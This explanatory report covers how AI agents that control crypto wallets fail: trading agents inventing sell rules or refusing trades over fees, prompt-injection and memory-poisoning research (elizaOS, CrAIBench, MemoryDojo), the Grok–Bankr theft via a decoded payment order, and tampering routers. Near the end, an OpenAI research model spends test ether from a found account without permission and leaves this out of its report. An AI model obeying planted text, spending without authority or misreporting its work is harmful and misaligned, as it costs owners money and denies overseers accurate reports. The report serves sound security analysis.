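The numbering doesn't stop an agent from repeating a payment, because wallet software normally picks the next free number automatically. If number 57 has already gone through and the agent calls its payment tool again, the tool will use 58, and the network will treat it as a separate payment. To prevent the duplicate, the agent's software has to reuse 57 deliberately.

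Ordinary Solana transactions have no such number. Each one refers to a recent block and expires, typically after about a minute. The safe way to retry is to resend the same signed transaction, and to sign a new one only if the old one has expired without going through. The one-time authorizations used in x402 have the same limit as Ethereum's numbers, so an agent that signs a new one after a timeout may pay twice.

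An invoice number and a transaction number therefore work best together. Before sending anything, the software saves the invoice number and the signed transaction somewhere that a crash won't erase. After a restart, it looks up the invoice and resends that same transaction. A signing company or smart contract can also keep its own list of paid invoices, which prevents a second payment even if the agent has no record of the first.

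### Trading agents that misread their market

An agent can know its balance and past payments and still misunderstand what a trade will do. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It covers DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event on Base in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real ether for 12 *memecoins*, tokens whose value comes mostly from jokes and attention.

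All the agents used the same Qwen model. Users could write instructions and set five sliders, such as how often to trade and how much to risk, but could not pick individual trades. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy, sell or do nothing. The event produced 7.5 million such decisions, roughly 300,000 blockchain actions and about $20 million in trading volume.

The authors belong to DX Research Group, the company behind the product, so they had an interest in presenting it as reliable. Others can check the trades on a public blockchain, but the findings about the agents' reasoning come from the company's own logs, and most of those findings come from tests before launch.

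In those tests the team revised the agents' instructions 24 times over about three weeks. They replayed 3,000 recorded situations to compare versions, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classify 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning. They report five recurrent errors:

| Error | Main change to the instructions | Measured effect in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selling because of invented rules, such as "Rule A" | Describe past decisions as context, and forbid invented rules | Fell from 57% to 3% of sell decisions |
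| Refusing to trade because of fees | Mention the fee alongside typical price moves | Fell from 32.5% to under 10% of decisions to observe |
| Selling a token just before a payout to its holders | Explain the payout before the price crash | Share of capital invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Treating suggested numbers as targets | Replace the numbers with comparisons | Higher activity settings led to more trading again |
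| Trading at fixed intervals | Forbid fixed rhythms, and filter repeated decisions from memory | Fell, but the paper gives no figure |

The invented rules spread through the agents' memory. An agent that had justified a sale with "Rule A" could find the rule in its record of past decisions and apply it again, paying a fee each time. The drop from 57% to 3% is large, but the new instructions also forbade agents to name such rules, so some may have kept following a rule without mentioning it. A classifier that reads only the written reasoning would miss them.

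The fee problem depended heavily on where one sentence appeared in the instructions. When "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph, 3% of the reasoning samples mentioned fees. When the team moved it to the first paragraph, keeping the market and model the same, 74% did, and the agents treated the fee as a reason to stay out of the market.

The agents' concern about fees was reasonable, since buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.5%. Barton and colleagues responded by mentioning the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, which makes 4.5% look small. But a token that moves 30% a day can fall as easily as rise, so the size of the move doesn't show that a trade is worth its fee. The study measures whether agents stopped citing fees, not whether they were right to stop. Each swap also carried a 2% protocol fee, or about $400,000 on $20 million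 of volume. If the company kept any of that, it gained when agents traded more.

The payout error is the clearest case of agents misunderstanding the market. The event periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and used the money in its pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received a share of the leading token as compensation. When a token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, its price crashed, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. They took the crash as proof of a bad investment, although holding the token could have paid more than selling it.

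The team rewrote the explanation so that the payout came first, and the share of capital invested nearly doubled. They interpret this as evidence that agents can reason about an unfamiliar rule when it is explained clearly. That is plausible, but the final instructions also warned that selling early could forfeit the compensation and add fees, which comes close to advising the agents to hold. The share of capital invested doesn't show whether the agents understood the rule or made money from it.

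Numbers in the instructions caused problems even when the team meant them as rough guidance. For each activity setting, the team had specified a minimum share of decisions in which the agent should only observe. The agents treated these minimums as targets, and those on the highest setting traded in 8.3% of decisions, compared with 10.7% for those on the middle setting. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an order to hold exactly a third, and kept trading to restore that share.

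The team did not change the instructions after the event began. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted transactions settled, but this counts only those that had passed the platform's checks. It also doesn't measure whether a trade was sensible, because a sale based on an invented rule settles like any other.

Agents in the live event could also easily misjudge the market by mistaking each other's trades for independent demand. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within an hour. They could not communicate, but each purchase raised the price and volume figures that the others read a few minutes later. Much of the apparent demand came from copies of the same model responding to the same data. The paper also counts 3,878 occasions on which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. Barton and colleagues do not claim to have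 isolated the cause, and human traders also follow crowds.

Most users probably lost money. Even in the most successful group of active users the paper identifies, 87 people who set the sliders and wrote strategies but never used the chat, only 41% finished with a profit. Users who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who only asked the agent to outperform. Users were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference may be due to more experienced traders writing better instructions.

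Barton and colleagues found that searching old text for relevant memories often made errors more likely, because prices, settings and strategies had changed since. They relied mainly on current records instead. Before each decision, the software gave the agent a fresh list of its tokens, with the balance, average purchase price and holding time for each. Such a list would have shown Lobstar Wilde its 52 million tokens before it bought any more.

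## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads and remembers

An agent with accurate information about its wallet and the market can still lose money by following a stranger's instructions. A wallet agent reads a lot of text written by other people, and any of them can put instructions in it without breaking into anything.

*Instruction injection*, usually called prompt injection, means planting text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows it as instructions. The person who plants the text has no right to command the agent, and the agent's owner often never sees the text.

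### What counts as injection

People use "prompt injection" for more than one kind of attack. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes indirect injection, which comes from outside material such as a web page, from direct injection, in which a user types the attack into the chat to override the developer's instructions. Only the indirect kind fits the definition above, because in a direct attack the user is entitled to talk to the agent.

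The best-known direct case was a public game in November 2024. The makers of an agent called Freysa gave it control of a prize fund, instructed it never to pay the money out, and invited people to persuade it otherwise. Players paid a fee for each message, and most of the fees went into the fund. Hundreds of attempts failed before one player told the agent that its payment function was for accepting incoming money and offered a small donation. The agent called the function and sent the player the whole fund, about $47,000. This was not theft, since the rules allowed it, and the model is long out of date. But the game showed that an instruction never to pay is only part of the text a model processes, and other text can override it.

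Injection also differs from theft of the key. A thief who has the key signs transactions without the agent, so the model's behaviour makes no difference. With injection, the attacker does not take the key but gets the agent to request a payment in the usual way.

Ordinary fraud, a lie about the facts that could also deceive a person, is harder to tell apart from injection. One test is whether an agent that treats outside text only as information, never as instructions, would still pay. If so, the attack is fraud; otherwise it is injection.

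Suppose an owner tells an agent to pay the bills that arrive by email, and a thief sends it a false invoice. The answer depends on what the invoice contains:

| Content of the false invoice | What the agent gets wrong | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| A bill for work nobody did | Whether the owner owes money | Fraud |
| New payment details for a real supplier | Where the supplier receives money | Fraud |
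| A claim that the owner has approved the bill | What the owner has ordered | Borderline |
| An order to send the rest of the balance somewhere | Who may give orders | Injection |

The claim of approval is hard to classify because it is phrased as a fact but works as an order. An agent's job is to do what its owner wants, so a lie about the owner's wishes can direct what it does. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an email misrepresents the owner's preferences so that the agent will forward outgoing invoices to an outsider. It makes sense to count such lies as injection, because the attacker is impersonating the owner.

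All four invoices could make the agent pay without authority, since the owner agreed to pay only genuine bills. An agent trained to ignore orders in emails would resist the last invoice but might still pay the first. Preventing that payment requires checking the invoice against the owner's purchase records.

### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model instead receives its owner's instructions and strangers' text as one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also part of the sequence, and no mechanism ensures that the model treats strangers' text only as data.

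Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe everything the model reads before it acts as a context with four parts:

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*)

Here *p* is the user's requests, *d* is data from outside, *k* is fixed knowledge, and *h* is the stored history of earlier interactions. The model gives each possible series of actions a probability based on the whole context, and the agent takes the most probable one. An attacker who can add text to *d* or *h* looks for words that make a theft the most probable action. Since the probability depends on all four parts, text the attacker adds to *d* can outweigh the user's requests in *p*.

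Developers try to teach models which instructions to follow. Under an *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues describe, each input is labeled with its source. Training rewards the model for putting the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool's output. This works much of the time, but the model still has to recognize where text came from. GPT-Red, an attacking model described in the paper of the same name, learned to write search results that imitated the target model's own reasoning. In a test with simulated data, the target treated the planted reasoning as its own and sent the data out.

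A rule to ignore every instruction in outside text would not work either, because owners often want the agent to follow some of them. An owner may ask it to set up an account by following a guide, or to pay the amount listed by a merchant's server. In each case, the model has to judge which instructions the owner's request covers.

### Where a wallet agent meets strangers' text

Some agents answer the public on X or the chat service Discord, so anyone with an account can write to them, as people did with Grok and the trading agent Bankr. Patlan and colleagues connected elizaOS to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of the agent's posts with a plain request for 0.001 ether. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real ether.

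Web pages can contain instructions in text that people don't see, such as words in the same colour as the background. Instructions can also be in the advertisements, reviews and comments that others place on a trustworthy site, or inside a picture. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious link printed on it. Agents that pursue an aim over many steps are likely to read the most pages, since they may also follow financial news and market trends, as the 2025 survey *SoK* describes.

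Attackers can also put instructions on the blockchain itself, in the names of tokens. A token's creator chooses its name, and Ethereum's token standard sets no maximum length, so the name can be a whole paragraph. Anyone can send tokens to any address, and the recipient normally can't refuse them. An agent that only checks its own balance can therefore still read an attacker's text.

Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on proposals. An agent that votes for its owner has to read the proposals and the discussion around them. Instructions planted in this text are hard to spot because they resemble the arguments next to them, which also urge readers to act.

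A tool that works correctly can still deliver planted text, because a service that looks up token names or news returns text that other people wrote. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of agentic commerce, notes that agents get market data and execute trades mainly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. An agent therefore often receives strangers' text through the same connection it uses to trade.

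Any of this text can also end up in the agent's stored memory, where it may affect payments long after the original page or message is gone. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories did more harm when they came through tools or other agents than through user input.

### False memories in elizaOS

After the test on X, Patlan and colleagues tried a simple defence: they put outside text between markers and told the model to treat everything inside as data. This stopped the plain request for ether, but failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. elizaOS kept one history for all its users, sessions and platforms and included it in the model's context, so the stranger's request looked like another genuine transfer.

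The researchers then planted a false memory. On Discord, an attacker sent the agent a harmless question about flowers along with an invented record of earlier exchanges in elizaOS's own format. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Later, a user on X asked the agent to send some ether. The invented record was now part of the agent's history, and it sent the ether to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network.

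The victim had never dealt with the attacker and was using a different platform. Restarting the agent would not have helped, because elizaOS keeps its history in a database. The researchers also redirected a transfer on a test network for Cosmos, a family of blockchains, by writing a false instruction directly into an agent's database. This attack is harder because the attacker first needs access to the database.

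The researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure how often such attacks work. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. The tasks cover trading, voting, digital collectibles, and basic operations such as transfers. In half of the experiment, the attack was in data returned by tools, and in the other half it was in a memory given to the agent. The researchers tested each model with ordinary instructions, instructions with security warnings, and instructions to get the user's confirmation before any transaction.

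These are results for the trading tasks, as the share of attacks that achieved their goal:

| Model | Planted text, ordinary instructions | Planted text, security warnings | False memory, ordinary instructions | False memory, security warnings | False memory, confirmation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 12% | 79% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 0.3% | 74% | 57% | 36% |
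| GPT-4o | 75% | 22% | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 55% | 95% | 94% | 54% |

Security warnings made Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o much better at resisting planted text but had less effect on false memories. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest model tested, which followed about 1% of planted texts and 55% of false memories across all the main tasks and all three sets of instructions.

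Requiring confirmation looks like the best of the written defences, but it also interfered with ordinary work. With no attack under way, GPT-4o completed 68 of the 78 trading tasks under ordinary instructions and only 11 when it had to ask first. Presumably nobody was there to answer, so it stopped and waited, which may partly explain why the defence looks so effective.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much more dangerous false memories are. A real attack can fail because the false memory is never stored or never retrieved, but CrAIBench starts with the memory already stored and always gives it to the model. In a printed example, the memory also reaches the model in a message marked as the user's, and developers train models to give users' messages more weight than tool results.

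Extra training worked far better than written warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests to which they had added false memories, along with 3,000 ordinary requests. Of 121 attacks, 85.1% succeeded before the training and 1.7% (two attacks) succeeded after it. The model also completed 85.1% of its tasks while under attack, up from 44.6%. However, each task needed only one step, and the paper reports no attempt to rewrite the attacks to get around the training.

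### False memories in newer models

Newer models have replaced all the ones in these tests. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six later models and included the steps that CrAIBench leaves out. They gave each model a document with text designed to make it save a false memory about its user. They separately tested whether a stored false memory would come up in a new conversation and change what the model did.

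The table shows results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the later request was on a related subject:

| Model | Stored the memory | Memory came up later | Acted on it once it came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 95% | 80% |

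Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest, mainly because it rarely saved the false memory. When a false memory was already in place, the model acted on it more than half the time. The storage figures are for models that write their own memories. Most were lower when a separate program wrote them, and GPT-5.5's figure was then 47%. The paper's estimates for the whole sequence, from document to action, range from 3% to 66% depending on the model.

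When the later request was on an unrelated subject, the whole sequence succeeded at most 5% of the time. That offers a wallet's owner little protection, because a false memory about where to send payments is related to every payment and would tend to come up when it could do harm.

Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to measure how much a single planted text can affect later tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna through series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, and planted text in one tool result during the first task of each series. They tested this with five memory systems. When the texts were refined for each system, the model carried out the attacker's aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks of the same type.

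The attack was much weaker when the tasks were mixed and the agent already had about 50 sessions of harmless history, succeeding in 0% to 5% of later tasks. This was partly because the software had more stored text to choose from when it searched the memory. But with one memory system, 45% of the runs still included at least one success, which may be all an attacker needs to empty a wallet.

Planted text can also spread within an agent's memory. If the agent obeys the text and saves a record of what it did, the record makes the behaviour look like established practice. The trading agents in DX Terminal Pro spread their invented "Rule A" in much the same way, without any attacker.

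*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that agents stored 98% of planted memories on average and acted on about 60%. Such figures probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been in use for a long time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticizes an earlier study, which found similarly high rates, for testing under largely idealized conditions. The drop MemoryDojo recorded when the agent's memory was fuller supports that criticism.

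### Whether training can cure it

If extra training cut false-memory attacks from 85% to 2% on a small model, more training might seem to be the answer. The argument against this has four premises:

1. A model receives orders and outside text in one sequence, and only its training separates them.
2. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but can't guarantee that no text will work.
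3. Attackers can keep trying until they find text that works.
4. One success can cost the owner everything in the wallet, with no way to get it back.

If all four are true, training alone cannot make an agent's wallet safe.

The claim about a single sequence is true of today's language models, although some designs keep outside text away from the part of the system that gives orders. The lack of a guarantee is also hard to dispute, since nobody can test a model on every possible text. But banks employ clerks without a guarantee that they will never be tricked, so the argument depends on how often attacks succeed and how many attempts an attacker gets.

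People who hope training will protect agents can cite the low success rates of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from late 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had the advantage of seeing the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. However, an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, so an owner who read only that reply would not have noticed the attack.

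OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks in a collection from that competition, although the scoring wrongly counted one as a success. Even GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in an exercise based on the same scenarios. These figures are OpenAI's own. GPT-5.6 did less well against strong attacks that OpenAI had kept out of the training, resisting from just over 50% to 89% of them, depending on the set. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

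Attackers also adapt. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried two existing automated attack methods on GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and both scored 0%. They then trained an attacking model in a new way, and it succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model it had not trained against. The tasks involved shopping, software and daily life, not wallets, but the results show that a score of 0% against existing attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist better ones.

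The results for Luna and Terra also show how much the versions of GPT-5.6 differ. This may explain part of the gap between these results and those of Wallace and colleagues, who refer only to "GPT-5.6".

Written defences have the same weakness as training. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to improve the warnings in the models' instructions, which cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored action-related false memories to 2.5%. When they adapted the attack to the new warnings, the rate rose to 37.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero even against the adapted attack.

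New models don't always resist planted instructions better than earlier ones. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of planted text, found that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. It also found that attacks can do damage even when the model doesn't follow them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.4% of attacks, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when planted text was present.

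A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^100). This calculation overstates the risk because in some situations no attack works. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues succeeded 18.3% of the time with one attempt and 45.0% with ten. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have succeeded 87% of the time.

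Attempts are also cheap, because a reply on X costs nothing and the thief can send the same text to thousands of agents. As with address poisoning, an attack that nearly always fails can still make money. Training that cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.05% would spare most owners, but the thief might not stop trying.

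## Transfers ordered or made without authority

A thief can take money from a wallet by planting text for the agent to read, breaking into the agent's control panel, altering its messages in transit or stealing its key. An agent can also spend someone else's money without their consent when no thief is involved.

A payment has *authority* if the order comes from the owner of the funds or someone the owner allows to give such orders, and the payment falls within what the owner agreed to.

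Software can't observe consent, so it checks for something that usually goes with it. Each of the usual checks can pass when the owner has agreed to nothing:

| What the system checks | Who can pass the check without the owner's consent |
|---|---|
| A valid signature | Anyone who has the private key |
| A login to the agent's control panel | Anyone who gets into the panel |
| A message from a particular account | Anyone who can influence what that account posts |
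| A tool call in the correct format | Any service that carries messages between the model and the wallet |

### Grok's reply and Bankr's payment

Bankr is an AI trading agent that takes orders in plain language, including from public posts on X. On 4 May 2026 it reported sending 3 billion DRB, a token on Base, to a stranger's address. The tokens came from a wallet tied to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* values them at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* at nearly $174,000.

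Grok had a wallet because Bankr automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered this one. Under Bankr's rules, whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, so xAI could spend a six-figure sum it may never have known about.

The attacker sent Grok an encoded message on X. Grok decoded it in a public reply, and the decoded text was a payment order addressed to Bankr. Bankr's agent read the reply and sent the tokens. The attacker's message has since disappeared, so this account is based on other posts from the time, which CryptoSlate reviewed.

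The reply came from Grok's account, so Bankr's check passed. When a person's account posts a payment order, the person probably wants the payment, but much of what a chatbot's account posts is whatever strangers have asked it to write. Security researchers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning that its user gets it to exercise a power the user lacks.

Bankr called the attack prompt injection. The term fits Bankr's own agent, which obeyed an order that a stranger had planted in Grok's reply, but it is less accurate for Grok, which decoded a message for someone who was entitled to ask. Bankr could solve the problem by ignoring Grok's replies. xAI could train Grok to refuse to repeat payment orders, but it would then have to anticipate every program on X that might act on those replies.

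0xDeployer said an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to stop one model from passing planted instructions to another, but the team lost this block when it rewrote the agent. Cequence, a security vendor, claims instead that the attacker bypassed the block by giving the wallet a membership token that opened another route. 0xDeployer's version is more credible, since he is in a better position to know what the code contained and his explanation makes his own company look careless. It also suggests that keeping a test for every known attack and running it on each new version would be a simple precaution.

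Accounts differ on how the wallet got the membership token, an *NFT* (a one-of-a-kind token) that reportedly gave it wider transfer powers within Bankr. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, while CryptoSlate reports that the wallet already held it. Neither quotes Bankr on the point. If BeInCrypto is right, there was a second failure of authority, because a stranger could expand the wallet's powers just by sending it a token.

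### Who could forgive the missing 20%

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force disagreed, calling the incident theft and saying the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

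Both sides agree on the 80% figure. The Task Force's version explains why an anonymous thief would give up most of the money, but it is the claim of one party to the dispute. The attacker had quickly sold the tokens, so it is unclear whether the 80% refers to the number of tokens or their value.

A bounty needs the consent of whoever owns the money, and it is unclear who owned it here. xAI controlled the account but did not administer the wallet. Bankr says it neither holds the wallet's keys nor has custody of it. The DRB community holds the same kind of token, but that doesn't give it a claim to Grok's. So nobody was clearly entitled to order the original payment or to let the attacker keep a fifth of it.

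Bankr has since put a stronger block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer also pointed to settings owners can use, including one that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. That setting would not have protected Grok's wallet, because an owner has to turn it on and this wallet had no administrator.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, about two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its users' wallets. It paused transactions and promised to reimburse every loss, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

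AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* put the victims' losses at $150,000. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. That total may include money from elsewhere, so it is not an estimate of what these users lost. The $150,000 figure is the better guide, although it is close to the sum taken from Grok's wallet and could come from confusing the two incidents.

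Yu thought the attacker had again abused the trust between Grok and Bankr to get transactions signed. His main reason seems to have been the resemblance to the earlier theft. The attacker may instead have had the wallets' private keys. MEXC reported that Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur who lost control of a Bankr wallet linked to his AI assistant project, said there was no evidence that anyone else had logged in to the Bankr account, which gives this explanation some support.

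Allred's evidence, the absence of a strange login, is weaker than it first appears because it fits both explanations. It makes a stolen password unlikely, but an attacker who gives orders through posts on X doesn't need to log in to Bankr either.

Yu's theory has a bigger gap. Bankr ties each wallet to one X account, so a reply from Grok should be able to spend only from Grok's wallet. To empty 14 other people's wallets, the attacker would also have needed a flaw that let one account give orders for another, or a way to make each victim's own account or agent post the order. An attacker with stolen keys would have needed neither. Stolen keys would also explain why the victims saw nothing unusual in their accounts, but not how the attacker got 14 keys and apparently no more.

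Stolen keys are therefore a somewhat more likely cause, but no published investigation appears to have settled the matter. Bankr's logs probably could. If the payments began as orders to Bankr, the logs should contain those orders. If a thief signed the transactions elsewhere, the blockchain would show payments with no matching entry in the logs. The cause matters to the victims because a pause at Bankr stops false orders but not a thief who has the keys. If the keys were stolen, the only safe response is to move the remaining funds to a new wallet.

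### AIXBT's control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X. In March 2025 it sent about 55 ether, then worth roughly $105,000, to an attacker. The agent's maintainer said that the attacker had broken into the operators' control panel and queued orders there, though many people assumed that someone had manipulated the model with prompts.

The attacker ordered the payment through the panel that operators used to instruct the agent, and the agent had no way to tell the attacker from its operators. This was not injection, because an agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would still have made the payment. Training the agent better would not have helped, but a stronger login might have, as might a rule that no one could move that much money through the panel alone.

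### Services that alter a model's messages

A developer's software often reaches a language model through a *router*, a service that forwards requests to model providers and returns their answers. Routers let developers use several providers through one account, often at a lower price, or reach a provider that restricts access in their region.

The connection to a router is encrypted, but the router reads the request in plain text, opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, and reads the answer before passing it on. If the answer contains a tool call, the router can change the call's values without changing its format. The agent's software would then execute a call that the model did not produce.

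*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed whatever tool calls came back, and watched for unexpected behaviour. They also exposed credentials to the routers and monitored those credentials for misuse.

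| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted credential for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Took ether using a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers altered tool calls. One of the 28 paid routers did so, but a sample that small gives little evidence about whether paying makes a developer safer. The true rate among paid routers could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 18%. The routers tested came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and do not represent the services that large companies use.

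The count may be too low for the routers tested, because a router that altered sessions only under conditions the tests didn't meet could have passed them all. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes two routers that hid what they were doing in this way. One altered nothing until it had handled 50 requests, and the other altered only sessions that ran without human approval and involved certain programming languages.

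Someone stole the ether by using the researchers' private key, not by altering a payment. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the key passed through the router as ordinary text and was later used to empty the account. The loss was under $50. This theft could not have happened to a wallet whose key never enters the model's conversation.

The nine routers that altered tool calls changed commands in coding tasks, and the study does not report any that redirected a payment. But a payment is also a tool call, so a router that can replace a download address can also replace a recipient's address. The resulting transaction would carry a valid signature from the owner's wallet.

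The model has read nothing malicious and has given the right answer, but the router then changes that answer, so no improvement in the model can prevent the attack. People call this injection because the router "injects" code. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites separate work by Luo and colleagues, which also shows that an intermediary can rewrite a well-behaved model's response before the agent acts on it.

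Even an honest router can be unsafe. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, software that many developers use to run their own routers, and the code could read every request and response on affected systems. Routers also forward requests to other routers, and a developer sees only the first. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately insecure relays, and other operators began sending customers' traffic through them. The relays handled 440 coding sessions, and 401 of these approved every tool call automatically, so an altered command would have run without anyone reviewing it.

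The researchers also tested whether four agent frameworks would notice an altered tool call. The four included OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, the framework behind Lobstar Wilde. None checked that the call matched the model's output. They accepted the format of nearly all the altered calls, although a permission prompt or other barrier might still have stopped some from running.

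A filter on the developer's own machine, which allowed downloads only from approved sites and packages, helped against simple attacks. In an artificial test, it blocked every altered command and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time.

Liu and colleagues would prefer providers to sign each tool call, so that the agent's software could confirm that nobody had changed it. They found no major provider that does. Signatures wouldn't protect a key or password that a developer sends through the router, because the router reads it before the provider replies.

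### A model that spent someone else's test ether

In June 2026, a model at OpenAI made an unauthorized payment with no attacker involved. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes OpenAI's October report on the payment.

The model, an internal research version from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, was in training. Its task was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy smart contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. Sepolia charges fees in test ether, which has no market value. OpenAI did not give the model a funded wallet.

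The model first tried to get free test ether from services that give it to developers. When that failed, it searched accounts whose recovery phrases are public because programmers often reuse them when testing software. It checked 362 addresses, found one with enough test ether, and used that account to pay the fees. The owner remains unidentified, and OpenAI has not disclosed the amount, according to the Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

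Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently". The model therefore went beyond what it was allowed to do but, as far as OpenAI's published wording shows, did not break an explicit prohibition. The only check on the payment was the network's signature check, which anyone who knew the public phrase could pass.

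Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's recorded reasoning about whether using a publicly known key was ethical. The model concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia's ether was worthless.

Neither reason amounts to permission. A public recovery phrase lets anyone spend the money, but somebody may still be using the account. The test ether's lack of market value reduces the harm, but the model had just failed to get any for free and found it useful, so its owner could have found it useful too. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its judgment about harm for the account holder's permission.

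The model's theft was trivial and partly defensible. Many programmers would have done the same without much guilt, and people who put test ether in an account with a public phrase can't reasonably expect it to stay there.

The model's reasoning is more worrying, because half of it would also apply to real money. Ethereum's main network has accounts with exposed keys too, and Shao and colleagues collected millions of such keys from programmers' websites. A model that treats an exposed key as a sign of abandonment could empty one of those accounts. But this model also relied on the ether being worthless, and nobody knows what it would have done if the ether had been worth something. One training run can't show that, or how often models behave this way.

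The model told OpenAI that it had completed the task and did not mention whose ether had paid for it. The published excerpts from its reasoning do not include a decision to hide anything, though some headlines treated the omission as a cover-up, and models often leave details out of their summaries. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, anyone relying on the summary would not have known whose ether was spent. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that OpenAI learned of the payment three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

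The incident was one of 19 on OpenAI's public list of cases in which its models broke instructions or safety rules. In another, a model used an exposed API key without permission and then made up figures that it could not retrieve. In both cases, the model lacked something it needed for a task, found an exposed credential, and gave a final report that could not be trusted.

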